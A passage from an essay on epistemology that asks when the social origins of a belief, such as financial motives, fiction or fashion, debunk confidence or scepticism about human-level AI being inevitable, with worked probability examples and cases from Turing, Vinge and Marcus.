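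Still, the origin of a belief is sometimes relevant. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you discovered that you believed this only because someone had slipped you the pill, you should stop being sure until you had looked it up, because you would have believed it whoever had won. But the discovery wouldn't show that the belief was false, since Napoleon did lose.

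To debunk the belief, a social explanation must show that people would hold it even if it were false. In that case, the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it. Showing that they have a motive is not enough. A plumber who tells you that you need a new boiler stands to earn money from replacing it, but if water is pouring through the ceiling, he would be unlikely to say so if the boiler were fine.

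The condition comes in degrees. Suppose you think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then learn that Ann believes it. If people like Ann have a 90 percent chance of believing it whether or not it is true, you have learned nothing about the claim and should stay at 50 percent. If they have a 60 percent chance of believing it when it is true and only a 15 percent chance when it is false, the claim is now four times as likely to be true as false, and you should move to 80 percent.

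### An investor, a researcher and a reader

An investor puts most of his savings into an AI company and then becomes certain that AGI is inevitable. He would probably have become just as certain if AGI were not inevitable, because he would own the same shares and want just as much to be rich. His certainty is therefore not evidence, for him or anyone else. It could count as evidence if he had studied the technology first and bought the shares because he was impressed. The two cases look alike to other people, and he may not be able to tell them apart himself. One clue is whether bad news has ever made him less sure.

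Even in the worse case, the debunking applies only to him. If he defends his belief with METR's chart, the chart is no better or worse as evidence because he bought the shares, and someone without shares can examine it.

A researcher thought in 2023 that language models would never produce an important original proof. After the Navier–Stokes result, she changed her mind and concluded that people can probably build human-level AI. Her colleagues may have celebrated the result and her employer may have profited from it, but neither fact discredits her belief, because if models had been unable to do such mathematics, there would have been no proof and she would still have her doubts. Douglas Hofstadter had a similar change of mind, saying in 2023 that recent AI systems had overturned some of his deepest beliefs about the subject.

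But suppose she has also come to believe that human-level AI is inevitable. The proof can't justify that belief, because it would still have appeared in 2026 even if governments were going to ban the research in 2030 and enforce the ban for centuries. Her belief that nobody could stop the research must come from somewhere else, perhaps from Vinge's argument about competition, or perhaps only from working among people who take it for granted.

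Some evidence suggests that AI researchers as a group respond to results as she did. The forecast dates in the surveys by Grace and colleagues moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Judging by Gallup's poll, the public may be less responsive, though Gallup asked about the present, not the future. The test would require asking the same people year after year whether human-level AI is inevitable, and nobody has done that.

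The third believer has read science fiction since childhood and can't imagine a future without thinking machines. Novelists would have written about such machines whether or not anyone could build them, because they make good characters. They also wrote about voyages to the Moon, which later took place, and about time machines, which no one has built. If the novels are his only reason, his belief is no better supported than the one from Joyce's pill.

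Someone who got the belief from a novel may also have found an argument for it there, and that argument should be judged on its merits. Vinge wrote fiction and taught computer science, and his argument about competition would be no weaker if one of his characters had made it first. Fiction can also inspire people to build what it describes. Robert Goddard, who launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, said that H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* had gripped his imagination as a boy. A science fiction reader who becomes an AI engineer might likewise help to build what he read about, but he would need a much better reason than the novel to think he was bound to succeed.

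### The same test for sceptics

Sceptics have motives too. In the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing listed a "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible. He suspected it was strongest among intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more than others do. He didn't think it needed refuting and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

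Someone who doubts human-level AI for this reason would still doubt it if it were a year away, so her doubt is as poor a guide to the truth as the investor's certainty. Few people would admit to this motive, but Santoro and Monin's experiment on how people react to news of advances in AI suggests that it is real.

Professional interests are just as common among sceptics. A translator, a philosopher or a lecturer in English may dislike the idea that a machine could do the job, and anyone who has published a book denying that machines can think will find it embarrassing to change their mind. Doubt has sometimes been fashionable, too. After the funding cuts that followed Lighthill's report, a British scientist who talked about human-level machines risked looking foolish. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Fisher and Severini quote, said that the vast majority of researchers in universities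 and industry were deeply sceptical of optimism like Kurzweil's. If we discount the confidence of 2026 because it is fashionable, we should discount some of the doubts of 2007 for the same reason.

Either side can easily accuse the other of self-interest. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, has called people who fear AI either "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", meaning executives who want regulation to keep out competitors. He has an obvious interest in saying so. People on both sides have motives, and they can't all be wrong, so a motive alone doesn't show that a belief is false.

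Oldenburg and Papyshev think that some critics of the industry are fatalists too, because they see the harms of AI as so deeply rooted in society that regulation is futile. This would be another form of determinism. But the one critical text they analyse in detail doesn't support this. In it, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, says that communities can refuse to build harmful systems.

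Shifting standards are the most serious problem for sceptics, because they can make a doubt immune to evidence. Changing the standard was reasonable after Deep Blue, but a sceptic who changes it every time a machine meets it may be unwilling to accept any test. Van Rooij and colleagues come close to this with their prediction about decoys, because it makes even a convincing success a reason for suspicion. But they also say that rigorous testing should expose a decoy, so a system that kept passing such tests for years would count against them.

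We can tell the two kinds of sceptic apart by asking them in advance what would change their minds. Gary Marcus gave his answer in a list of ten tasks he wrote with Miles Brundage. If a machine does the required eight and Marcus accepts the result, his earlier doubts will have depended on what machines could do. If he then calls for ten new tasks, he will need to explain what was wrong with the old ones.
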